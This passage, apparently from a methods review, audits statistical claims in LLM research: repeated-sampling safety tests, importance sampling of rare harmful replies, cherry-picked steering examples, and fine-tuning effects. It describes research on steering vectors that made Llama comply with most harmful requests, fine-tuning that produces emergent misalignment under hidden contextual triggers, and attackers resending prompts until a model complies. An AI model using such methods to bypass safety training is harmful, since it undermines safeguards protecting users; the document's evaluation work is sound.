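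Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, adapts a method from engineering, where testers put components under stress to make faults appear sooner. Broadwater tested four models on 90 prompts from a safety benchmark. With three replies per prompt at temperature zero, Gemma 3N scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. With 100 replies per prompt, also at temperature zero, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%.

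Broadwater concludes that shallow tests hide differences in reliability. Sampling depth can't explain this contrast, though, because the average of three samples has the same expected value as the average of 100. Scoring the deep test's replies with the shallow test's rule gives 0.876 for Gemma and 0.924 for GPT-OSS. Random variation in the shallow test should be at most about 2.4 points for Gemma, so something other than the number of replies probably differed between the two tests.

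Deeper sampling helps identify prompts that fail only occasionally. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of producing three clean replies in a row, but only a 0.6% chance of producing 100. In Broadwater's results, the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the deep test for all four models. The k-sample formula predicts such a drop even when the average failure rate is the same.

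The comparison between models depends heavily on what counts as a failure:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.3 |
| Also replies that don't clearly refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

These rates come from repeated runs at temperature zero, like those in Larsen's refusal study, so they may not match what users see under sampling. Failure rates for three of the models changed little at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.8, but GPT-OSS's fell from about 8% to about 3%. Most of its failures at temperature zero were gibberish, which greedy decoding may have caused.

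### Probabilities too small to sample

Plain sampling becomes impractical for very rare behaviors. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million samples, none of which show the behavior. Estimating a rate of one in a billion to within about 10% takes around 100 billion samples.

Importance sampling reduces these numbers by drawing replies from an altered model that shows the behavior more often, then correcting for the alteration. Each reply y that shows the behavior gets a weight:

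weight(y) = P_original(y) / P_altered(y)

Replies without the behavior count as 0, and the average over all n replies is an estimate of the original model's rate. Suppose half of the altered model's replies are harmful, and each is 0.0002 times as probable under the original model. The estimate is 0.5 × 0.0002, or one in 10,000, and a few hundred replies are enough to calculate it.

Angell and colleagues make the altered model by steering the original away from refusing. To keep the two models similar, they can blend the models' token probabilities or switch back to the original after a number of tokens. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

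The reference values came from 10,000 plain samples, which are too few to check estimates far below 1 in 10,000. For example, the method produced an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4, but these samples can't show whether it is accurate.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective at eliciting harmful replies. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful replies was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most effective rewording. Even a very low upper bound for one prompt is therefore poor evidence that the model will refuse the same request when it is worded differently.

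Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested a method on rates they could verify independently. They train the altered model to make an event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. Most of their events are the appearance of a particular token in a short text. For these events, they can calculate a precise reference rate from ordinary samples by adding up the token's probability at each position until it first appears, even if it never appears in the samples. Evaluators with access to token probabilities could use the same calculation whenever a single token defines the behavior.

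For tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ in GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true rate. For rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method matched the accuracy of plain sampling with less than 1/800 of the compute, including the compute used to train the altered model. The reduction was much smaller for events that required three tokens, at most a factor of 35 when the tokens had to appear in a given order and 11 when any order counted. Plain sampling used less compute for the more common of these events.

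A 15-fold error is acceptable for deciding whether a rate is closer to one in a million or one in a billion, but too large to detect that an intervention halved the rate. When importance sampling fails, it also tends to underestimate the rate. If the original model can produce the behavior in a way that the altered model rarely does, most runs will miss it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights they observe can't rule this out.

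*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts techniques from statistical physics to explore possible texts by making small changes to them. When Yang and colleagues tried this approach on their own events, it was accurate for moderately common events but found no examples of events with rates below about 10⁻⁵.

Wu and Hilton estimated how often random inputs trigger a given token, comparing importance sampling with extrapolation from the model's internal activations. Both beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was usually more accurate. Extrapolation's advantage is that it works without finding an input that triggers the behavior.

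These methods need access to the model's weights or internal computations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for evaluators who can only query the model. It searches over prompts with the help of a second model.

Jones and colleagues used the ten highest rates in a small set of prompts to forecast the highest rate in a large set. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest rate among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one fixed harmful text. That probability takes a single pass through the model to compute, but it may differ from the rate of harmful replies in general.

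### Choosing between worst of k and an average

The worst of k samples is the right standard when a single bad output is enough to cause harm and someone can try the same prompt k times. An attacker who wants instructions for making a dangerous chemical can resend a request until the model complies, and a password that leaks once is no longer secret. The evaluator should set k to the number of attempts an attacker could realistically make.

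An average is more useful when harm adds up over many replies, as with flattery or factual mistakes. The expected number of failures is the number of replies multiplied by the average rate, if the tested prompts are representative of what users send. This holds even if failures come in clusters, but the formula for the probability of at least one failure requires independent samples.

The two standards differ because a behavior with a population rate of 1% can occur 1% of the time on every prompt, or every time on one prompt in a hundred. If 100 users each send a different random prompt once, the chance of at least one occurrence is 63% either way. If one user sends the same random prompt 100 times, the chance is still 63% in the first case but only 1% in the second.

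Jones and colleagues therefore distinguish the highest rate on any prompt from the aggregate risk, which is the chance that one reply to each of n prompts includes at least one occurrence:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − r(x₁)) × (1 − r(x₂)) × … × (1 − r(xₙ))

The worst of k also becomes insensitive to an intervention's effect when k is large. If an intervention lowers a rate from 50% to 5%, the chance of at least one occurrence in 100 samples falls only from almost 100% to 99.4%, so a tenfold reduction looks like almost no change. The reduction would still matter to ordinary users, who usually send a request once, but it would do little to stop an attacker with 100 attempts.

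In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) list mixing single-attempt and many-attempt results as a common fault in safety research. A jailbreak that works within 100 attempts may be weaker than one that works 60% of the time on the first attempt. If researchers publish the counts for every prompt, readers can avoid this confusion by calculating the average, the upper bound, and the worst of k for any k up to the number of samples.

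## Auditing demonstrations of steering

Papers about steering often open with a before-and-after example. Such an example may only be incomplete, because it doesn't show how often the effect occurs or on which prompts. It can also mislead readers if other completions or prompts contradict what they would naturally conclude from it. To tell whether an example is misleading or only incomplete, a reader needs to know how the researchers arrived at it.

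### What to ask about a printed example

- **How did the researchers choose the prompt?** Some prompts already invite the behavior, so a small push is enough.
- **How did they choose the vector, layer and strength?** If they tried many combinations on the printed prompt, the example shows the best result of a search.
- **How many completions did they generate, and how did they pick the printed one?** Suppose one steered completion in ten is striking. A researcher who prints the best of three will have a striking one 27% of the time, and a researcher who prints the best of 30 will have one 96% of the time.
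- **What does the unsteered model do when sampled?** It may show the behavior fairly often without any steering.
- **Did fluency or other abilities suffer?** A short example can look fine even if the vector damages longer texts or unrelated tasks.

### The activation addition examples

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. The method builds a steering vector from two short texts. For example, they recorded the hidden states of GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, as it processed the word "Love", and subtracted those for "Hate". They then used the difference to steer the model as it read a new prompt.

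The opening example uses the prompt "I hate you because". The unsteered model continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", and the steered model with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

Turner and colleagues sampled both completions at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.3, with random seed 0 and a penalty on tokens already in the text. Neither completion is therefore greedy, though the low top-p made many steps effectively greedy. They had fixed these settings before the experiments began, but later thought the top-p value unusual. They asked an outside researcher, who didn't know their settings, to find the best ones for the unsteered model. The researcher chose temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.5, and all the printed effects appeared again under those settings. Turner and colleagues also checked the effects with two other seeds.

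In the blog post that preceded the paper, the team disclosed that they had picked the opening pair from 30. They wanted a striking change of sentiment without profanity, and wrote that three pairs would have been enough if they had allowed it. The paper reprints the pair, but its reproducibility statement mentions only three completions per demonstration, so someone who reads only the paper will underestimate how selectively this example was chosen.

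For each of the paper's other examples, the researchers printed the most compelling of the first three pairs of completions and linked to all three. They had 12 vectors that they thought showed distinct abilities, but left out one because its first three completions were unimpressive. They found these vectors by trying different pairs of texts, usually with strengths from 3 to 20 and layers from 6 to 24. They also printed several failures.

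For some examples, all three pairs are public, so readers can check the ones that weren't selected for print. One vector came from "I talk about weddings constantly" minus "I do not talk about weddings constantly". All three steered completions mentioned weddings, and none of the unsteered ones did. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.1, the lowest possible with three samples per condition. The printed pair was typical of the three, and the evidence was incomplete only because the sample was so small.

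Another vector was meant to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In the printed example, people who want to see the tower "flock to the Vatican". In the other two steered completions, they go to Florence and to the French Quarter of New Orleans, while in all three unsteered completions they go to Paris. The vector stopped the model from naming Paris, but the printed example overstates how reliably it replaced Paris with Rome.

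A printed example of steering failing can also mislead. Turner and colleagues present adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" as ineffective, citing a steered completion that begins "you're a jerk". A reader of the blog post compared "Love" alone with "Love" minus "Hate" at equal strength, without knowing which was which. The reader judged "Love" alone more loving 15 times and "Love" minus "Hate" more loving 12 times, and found them equally coherent. The layer and strength may explain why "Love" failed in the printed example, but that example is poor evidence that subtracting "Hate" helps in general.

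### The tests that accompanied the examples

Turner and colleagues also ran quantitative tests. The table gives the main ones that compare steered and unsteered models. Disfluency measures how improbable the text is under another language model, so lower is better.

| Test | Model | Unsteered | Steered | Disfluency, unsteered and steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion mentions weddings | GPT-2-XL | about 2% | over 90% | not reported |
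| Positive continuation of a negative film review | OPT | 44.5% | 56.4% | 9.4, 21.0 |
| Positive continuation of a negative film review | Llama 3 8B | 41.7% | 66.9% | 6.1, 15.2 |
| Negative continuation of a positive film review | OPT | 17.5% | 43.2% | 9.0, 24.2 |
| Negative continuation of a positive film review | Llama 3 8B | 13.8% | 26.8% | 5.8, 8.6 |
| Average toxicity, from 0 to 1 | Llama 3 8B | 0.114 | 0.108 | 6.3, 6.7 |

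The wedding result is strong evidence of a large effect on one prompt, "I went up to my friend and said". The 90% comes from the best of the layers tried, but choosing the best layer could not plausibly turn a rate of 2% into 90%. The prompt was chosen because it gave the model an opportunity to bring up weddings, so the rate on other prompts could be much lower. In a broader test with 100 completions per topic, steering toward a topic made completions more relevant to it in almost every case, but only by 5% to 20%.

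The wedding test also used a different vector than the printed wedding example did. Its vector came from the single word "weddings" minus a space. The test supports the method in general, but doesn't measure the success rate of the printed example.

The film reviews test the "Love" minus "Hate" vector from the opening example on other models. Steering raised the rate of positive continuations by 12 points for OPT and 25 points for Llama 3, but both models had already turned more than 40% of negative reviews positive without it. Disfluency more than doubled in both models. The opening pair suggests a complete reversal from hatred to love and shows neither the high baseline nor the loss of fluency.

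The paper also reports that steering lowered OPT's toxicity from 0.134 to 0.112. However, Turner and colleagues reused baseline figures from an earlier paper, apparently including the one for unsteered OPT. The earlier researchers had sampled at top-p 1.0 without a repetition penalty, so part of this improvement may come from the decoding settings. The Llama 3 comparison doesn't have this problem, but the effect of steering there is much smaller.

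To check whether steering damaged other abilities, the team tested the "weddings" vector on 29,774 general-knowledge sentences and found a negligible effect on the probability of the right answer. The vector also barely changed the model's predictions of unrelated text. These tests used a strength of 1, while many of the printed examples used strengths from 3 to 15. In the blog post, the team reported that strengths above 3 began to damage the model's predictions in one layer, and acknowledged that some of their demonstrations probably reduced its capabilities.

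Steering can have side effects more serious than clumsy prose. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) studies vectors that weaken a model's safety training while steering it toward something else. It proposes finding the direction responsible for the damage and removing it from the vector, which preserves safety while keeping the intended effect. An example that shows only the intended effect would look much the same whether or not that direction had been removed.

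### Prompts that move the wrong way

Even a perfect measurement of steering's effect on one prompt may not apply to other prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat and measured the effect separately for each question in 40 sets. Every question had two possible answers, and most of the sets tested a personality trait or a behavior relevant to safety.

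For each question, they measured the difference between the two answers' logits at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results. A slope of 2 means each unit of strength adds 2 to the difference. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behavior it is supposed to promote.

The slopes varied widely within every set, and in several sets almost half of the questions had negative slopes. This is variance between prompts, not sampling noise, because the measurements came directly from logits. Sampling more completions from one question cannot reveal it.

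Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found the same pattern in 36 sets of questions with Llama 2 7B Chat. They tested seven ways of writing the training prompts, each with 250 training examples and 500 test questions per set. All seven raised the average difference between the logits, but steering moved about a third of the questions in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behavior.

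If a vector shifts the model's behavior the wrong way on a third of prompts and the intended way on the rest, a researcher who shows the result for one randomly chosen prompt will show the intended shift two-thirds of the time. With ten random prompts, the chance that all of them shift as intended is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2%. One completion or logit measurement on each of ten prompts is therefore a better test of a vector's reliability than 1,000 completions of one prompt.

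A vector with no real effect could also shift about 50% of questions in the wrong direction, because a shift of −0.01 counts the same as a shift of −3. But Tan and colleagues found that for some behaviors the slopes formed two separate clusters, one of them negative. For those behaviors, the vector consistently had the opposite of the intended effect on a large group of questions.

Some of the variation came from the format of the questions. Steering worked better when the corrigible answer was labeled "B" in one set of questions about corrigibility, and when the self-aware answer was labeled "A" in a set about self-awareness. This happened even though the training data were balanced between the labels. A demonstration on a single question could therefore succeed largely because of the letter assigned to the desired answer.

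Braun's thesis (dated 2025, posted online in 2026), which grew out of this work, gives a geometric explanation for the unreliability. Adding the average of the hidden-state differences tends to work when the differences from individual training examples point in similar directions. When they point in many directions, no single vector represents the behavior well, and Braun concludes that a constant shift is too simple. A reader can therefore ask whether the researchers checked how closely these directions agreed, which they can do before generating any text.

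All three works use Llama 2 7B Chat and multiple-choice questions largely from the same collection, so their results are less independent than they look. Tan and colleagues' second model offers some separate support, since behaviors that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other (a rank correlation of 0.77). They also found that vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked, though less well on average, with instructions added to the system prompt or user message. For Llama 2, the rank correlation between the original and changed prompts was 0.89.

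Earlier reports that steering shifted a behavior on average were therefore incomplete rather than false. A successful example would mislead readers if the vector shifted behavior the wrong way on nearly half of the other prompts. Pres and colleagues' example of the farsighted car buyer could mislead them in the opposite direction, because its printed text hid a large shift toward the intended behavior.

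### Printed successes in the concept-injection study

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used steering to test whether a model can detect changes to its own internal states. Lindsey told Claude Opus 4.1 that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one. In the first example, Lindsey added a vector built from text in capital letters. The model reported an injected thought and associated it with loudness or shouting. Without the vector, it reported nothing unusual.

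*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* prints several examples of Claude noticing an injection, but these successes alone would overstate how often it does so. The paper calls the first examples "intentionally cherry-picked" and also prints typical failures. It explains that the selection applied to the concepts and injection strengths, but not to the replies, which were generated at temperature zero.

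For a systematic test, Lindsey chose 50 words at random, built a vector for each and sampled replies at temperature 1. Another Claude model judged whether each reply showed that Claude had noticed the injection and named the right concept. The table gives the results for Opus 4.1.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Vector for a random word, at the best layer and strength | succeeded in about 20% of trials |
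| No vector | no false detections in 100 trials |
| Meaningless random vector, at a higher strength | detected in 9 of 100 trials |
| Random word, with an invitation to discuss any concept if it detected nothing | detected in 18% of 50 trials |
| Random word, with only the question "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" | 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness |

At a 20% success rate, the model failed in four trials out of five, even at the best settings. If each word had one trial, the Wilson interval runs from 11% to 33%. With zero false detections in 100 trials, the false-detection rate is below 3.0% at 95% confidence. The effect is therefore well supported, but it is much less frequent than a reader would infer from the printed successes.

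A vector for "bread" might make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought would give it an opening to do so. The test with an added invitation addresses this explanation by letting the model talk about any concept, whether or not it claims to detect a thought. The rate hardly changed. Lindsey also injected the vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

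The 20% isn't the success rate for the printed examples, because the two differ in decoding and choice of concepts. The model did better with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", and Lindsey writes that successful examples with emotional concepts were not hard to find. Repeated sampling at temperature 1 with the capital-letters vector would show whether the model detects it in most samples or in only a few.

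Lindsey told VentureBeat that the experiments were "kind of on hard mode", partly because the model had never encountered such a task in training. Later work suggests that the detection rate depends heavily on the conditions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, found moderate detection rates and no false detections across diverse prompts. In *Latent Introspection*, giving a model accurate information about how AI introspection works raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false detections rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

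*Latent Introspection* also shows that an intervention can have an effect that doesn't appear in a printed completion. In its sampled replies, the model denied that anyone had injected a concept. But when the researchers converted its intermediate hidden states into token predictions, they found clear signs of detection that faded in the final layers. A printed denial would have been representative of the model's replies but weak evidence that the injection had left no trace.

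### The case for printing examples

Reading completions is a quick way to discover effects that nobody has thought to measure. Turner and colleagues found several of their striking results within the first hour of using activation addition. Without reading completions, they would not have known that a test of wedding-related words was worth running. A rate also doesn't show what the behavior looks like. In the Eiffel Tower example, counting completions that avoided Paris would have given three successes, and only the text shows that one of them named New Orleans.

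Researchers looking for an effect can reasonably search for the most striking case, provided they report the search. They can then fix the vector, layer and strength, and test them on new prompts.

A steering vector trained on a single example can generalize. Researchers have trained such vectors to make a model more or less likely to produce a particular text in response to one prompt. They trained one on a single harmful request to make Llama 3.1 8B begin its reply with "Here's a step-by-step guide". After choosing the vector's strength by reading replies to a handful of other requests, they tested it on a standard benchmark of harmful requests. The model complied with 93.1% of them, compared with 30.0% when the researchers wrote a similar opening into its reply without steering.

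Even a vector trained on one example has to be evaluated on more than one. The researchers knew that theirs generalized only because they tested it on many other prompts. They also trained 24 one-example vectors for Gemma 2 2B. The best one got the model to comply with 96.9% of the benchmark's requests, but only three of the 24 exceeded 70%. Braun and colleagues likewise found that vectors built from 5 to 30 randomly chosen examples differed widely from one another, while those built from 200 to 500 were nearly identical. Anyone who presents a success from a one-example vector should therefore also report how many such vectors they trained and how the others performed.

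## Auditing claims about system prompts and fine-tuning

People often show the effect of a system prompt or fine-tuning with a screenshot or a few striking answers. The audit questions for steering examples apply to these too. For fine-tuning, there is also the question of whether the effect would appear in another training run, because retraining the same model on the same data can produce different behavior.

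### Polite and commanding prompts

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, tested whether it helps to be polite to a model. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. One version of the prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". They asked each model every question 100 times per version, which gave 19,800 answers for each version and model. The intervention changed a few words in the user's message, not the system prompt, but the same design works for system prompts.

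Changing the wording shifted GPT-4o's accuracy by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Meincke and colleagues list the ten largest differences in each direction, and 17 of these 20 remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 198 questions. But the 20 differences nearly cancel out, and together they change GPT-4o's average accuracy on the whole test by only 0.4 points. Someone with a screenshot of one question could therefore have claimed that politeness helps, hurts or does nothing, depending on the question.

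Across the whole test, they counted the questions that a model got right in at least 51, at least 90 or all 100 runs. For GPT-4o, "Please" and "I order" did not differ significantly at any threshold. For GPT-4o mini, "Please" was 6.6 points ahead of "I order" at the lowest threshold (p = 0.006) and level with it at the other two. Correcting for the six comparisons raises this p-value to about 0.04, which is weak evidence that politeness helps.

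The choice of threshold mattered more for another change. When Meincke and colleagues removed an instruction about how to format the answer, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right every time fell by 8.6 points, and GPT-4o mini's fell by 12.1. The share that each model got right in most runs changed by only 1.5 points, which was not significant. These figures support the claim that the instruction made correct answers more repeatable, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion that formatting is consistently important.

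All the runs were at temperature zero, where tiny numerical differences decide near ties between tokens, so the 61-point difference may correspond to a much smaller one at temperature 1. The significance tests also assume the runs are independent, which may be false if the server's load differed between the two versions.

### Did GPT-4 Turbo write less in December?

In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. Some suspected that it had learned from its training data that people work less in December. The developer Rob Lynch tested this by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task with two system prompts, one dated May and the other December. He sampled 477 completions with each prompt, and their average length was 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December. A t-test gave a p-value of about 0.0000002.

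BestHub's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, a secondary account, describes an attempt to reproduce Lynch's result with 80 completions per month, which gave a p-value of about 0.089. That isn't significant at the 5% level, but it is compatible with Lynch's result. Lynch's p-value implies a standard error of about 41 characters and a standard deviation of about 630 characters among completions for the same month. With 80 completions per month, the standard error would be about 100 characters, and a true difference of 212 characters would reach significance only 56% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 140 completions per month.

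Even if Lynch's difference is real, it doesn't establish that the model does less work in December. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the "winter break hypothesis" unproven, and more completions of the same task would not have changed that. Lynch's 954 completions compare two system prompts on one task. Any small edit to a system prompt might change the average length by 5%, so a better test would include the other ten months and several dates within each month. It would also need many tasks and a check of whether the shorter programs did less.

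Seryakov, in *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About*, describes making a similar mistake. Seryakov asked Llama 3.1 8B how to play a weak poker hand against a named opponent, 400 times per name. With one male and one female name, the model bet differently, and Seryakov concluded that it was sexist. With five names of each sex, the bets differed by individual name rather than by sex. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 then changed which names had an effect, and in which direction. Each comparison with the no-name baseline has a standard error of up to 3 points, so some of this change may be noise. But the first conclusion failed because Seryakov had tested only two names, which 400 samples per name can't make up for.

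### Personas that change the spread

A system prompt can also make a model's answers more or less variable. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (AAAI 2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave open-weight models two standard personality questionnaires with answers from 1 to 5. The system prompt told the model to be an assistant, a teacher, a Buddhist monk, or a person with an antisocial or schizophrenic profile. For each combination of model and persona, they shuffled the questions into 250 orders.

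As one might expect, the teacher had higher average scores on traits such as agreeableness, and the two clinical personas had higher average scores on traits such as psychopathy. Answers to the same question varied less for the monk than for the assistant, and more for the schizophrenic persona. The abstract attributes greater variability to "misaligned personas" in general, but the main text reports a significant increase only for the schizophrenic persona.

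These tests ran at temperature zero, so the spread came from the order of the questions. The model answered one question at a time with its earlier answers still in the prompt, so each order gave it a different context. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3. The standard deviation would be 0.3 if one order in ten changed an answer by one point. Someone comparing a pair of greedy completions from a single order could mistake such a change for an effect of the persona.

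Tosato and colleagues also compared models with and without step-by-step reasoning, this time at temperature 0.6. Reasoning made the answers vary more between runs, although in most of the model families it also made the model more confident in its answer. Probably each chain of reasoning makes the model confident in one answer, but different chains lead to different answers. Measuring the answer's probability after a single chain would miss that variation.

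### Emergent misalignment, question by question

In 2025, researchers found that GPT-4o sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on programming tasks with insecure solutions. They called this emergent misalignment. The best-known examples include answers that praise Nazis, but most of the fine-tuned model's answers are harmless.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment with about 800 answers per model to eight open-ended questions. A judge model scored each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and answers below 30 counted as misaligned. The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 7.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a control model trained on secure code.

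They report average scores for each question but not the rate of misaligned answers. The averages still put an upper limit on that rate. If a share r of the answers score below 30 and the rest score at most 100, the average must be below 100 − 70r.

| Question | Average score, secure code | Average score, insecure code | Highest possible misaligned share, insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is your wish? | 98.0 | 65.9 | 49% |
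| Ruler of the world | 96.7 | 66.8 | 47% |
| Three thoughts | 87.9 | 74.7 | 36% |
| Quick buck | 92.5 | 83.7 | 23% |
| Gender roles | 98.3 | 87.9 | 17% |
| Dinner party | 94.0 | 90.1 | 14% |
| Enough of my husband | 93.5 | 91.4 | 12% |
| I feel bored | 97.4 | 94.9 | 7% |

These limits average 26%, so the true shares must be much lower overall. Even at the limits, most answers to each question were not misaligned.

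For most of these questions, the greedy answer would therefore probably be harmless both before and after the fine-tuning, and a reader would conclude that the fine-tuning had changed nothing. If the greedy answer to the "wish" question were malicious, a reader might conclude that the model always gives malicious answers to it, when at least half of its answers are not malicious. Sampling one random answer to each of the eight questions would be a little more informative. At an average rate of 7.5%, the chance of at least one misaligned answer is at least 46%, compared with about 2% for the control.

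*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* describes another group's replication. When they asked their insecure-code model what it would do as ruler of the world, it promised in its first answer to make kindness mandatory and build "a global network of empathy centers". They found this quite unlike GPT-4o, but not nefarious. Schreiber and Goldstein's figures imply that a first answer to this question will usually not be misaligned even when the effect is present.

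The choice of questions also affects the overall rate. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the original researchers picked their eight questions after seeing which ones gave interesting answers, and reported 20% misaligned answers on them but only 6% on a preregistered set of 48. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, the insecure and secure models' average scores differed by 11.7 points on the eight questions and 6.5 on the 48. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that average harmlessness scores varied by question, from 73 to 99. They sampled 50 or 100 answers per question, enough to show that such differences are not just sampling noise.

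### Comparing with a control model

Fine-tuning on any data can change a model, so comparing a model fine-tuned on insecure code with the original doesn't show how much of the change came from the insecure code. In Schreiber and Goldstein's results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the original GPT-4o scored 75.5%, the secure-code model 83.0% and the insecure-code model 63.5%. The insecure-code model scored 12 points below the original but 19.5 below the secure-code model, because training on secure code raised the score.

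*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) includes all three versions (original, secure and insecure) of four models, with 30 answers to each of the eight questions. Alignment fell in all four models after insecure training.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* used a different control, an "educational" dataset. In the dataset of that name from the original research, users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, so writing it is not deceptive. Three runs had misalignment rates of 4.3%, 1.8% and 2.8% after 180 training steps on insecure code, while two runs on the educational data had rates of 6.3% and 7.3%. The intervals around all five rates are wide and overlap, so these runs don't show that the educational data caused more misalignment. But they also don't support the claim that deceptive code in particular caused the misalignment. A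 comparison with only the original model would have seemed to confirm that claim.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of the original team, suggests why controls can disagree. The original research had found no broad misalignment after training on the educational data. In the follow-up, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on that data seven times and sampled 100 answers per question at temperature 1. The rate of misaligned answers was near zero with the ordinary questions, but rose to 7.1% when they worded the questions like the training data, with a mention of class materials and "legitimate purposes". Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both wordings.

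A system prompt had a larger effect. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversations. Without a system prompt, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. With a system prompt asking for answers in the form of a Python string, 25% were misaligned, though the same prompt had no such effect on the original model. Without the system prompt, a harmless greedy answer would be representative, and even thousands of samples would not reveal the problem. Evaluators also have to vary the context and include prompts that resemble the training data.

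Some of their smaller effects are less certain. They trained another GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When asked about being bored on a fishing trip, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 0% for a road trip. The rates were 4.3% for a question about making money in the maritime industry and 1.4% for one about a seafood dinner party, again compared with 0%. If each rate comes from about 100 answers, Fisher's exact test gives p-values of about 0.003, 0.12 and 1 for the three differences. The three questions were also selected from a set of eight.

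### A preference for owls

In subliminal learning, first reported in 2025, a model picks up a preference from data that never mention it. For example, a "teacher" model with a system prompt about loving owls writes thousands of number sequences. A "student" model, fine-tuned only on those numbers, then names owls more often when asked for its favorite animal.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, measured this in Qwen2.5-7B by counting how many of 100 replies to each of 50 prompts contained the animal's name. They trained the students with Qwen's default system prompt and tested them with three system prompts. The table gives results for LoRA adapters of rank 8, where the rank sets how many weights the fine-tuning adds.

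| Animal | Before fine-tuning | After, same system prompt as in training | After, "You are ChatGPT" prompt | After, empty system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 39.0% | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 22.8% | 12.5% | 8.7% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 10.9% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 20.8% | 18.8% | 12.9% |

For owls, the rate rose more than eightfold, from about 65 replies in 5,000 to about 545. But if a prompt's owl rate is near the average of 10.9%, another animal probably ranks first, and the greedy reply names that animal both before and after fine-tuning. At 39%, "cat" could well rank first on many prompts. Someone comparing only greedy replies might therefore conclude that the preference for cats was transmitted but the preference for owls was not.

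The last two columns are hard to interpret because the table has only one baseline per animal, apparently measured with Qwen's default prompt. With the ChatGPT prompt, students named wolves in 16% to 20% of replies at every rank from 2 to 256, including ranks where training had little or no effect under the default prompt. The ChatGPT prompt probably makes the model name wolves more often, so comparing 18.8% with 8.9% would attribute an effect of the prompt to fine-tuning. The right baseline is the original model with the same system prompt.

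Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile product of LoRA, because it peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. That conclusion is well supported for the open-weight models they tested, but they acknowledge that earlier work found stronger and more consistent effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public.

### Safety after ordinary fine-tuning

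Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much this effect depends on chance. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, and repeated each run with five random seeds. They then gave every model 440 unsafe requests at temperatures of 0 and 0.7 and calculated the share it fulfilled.

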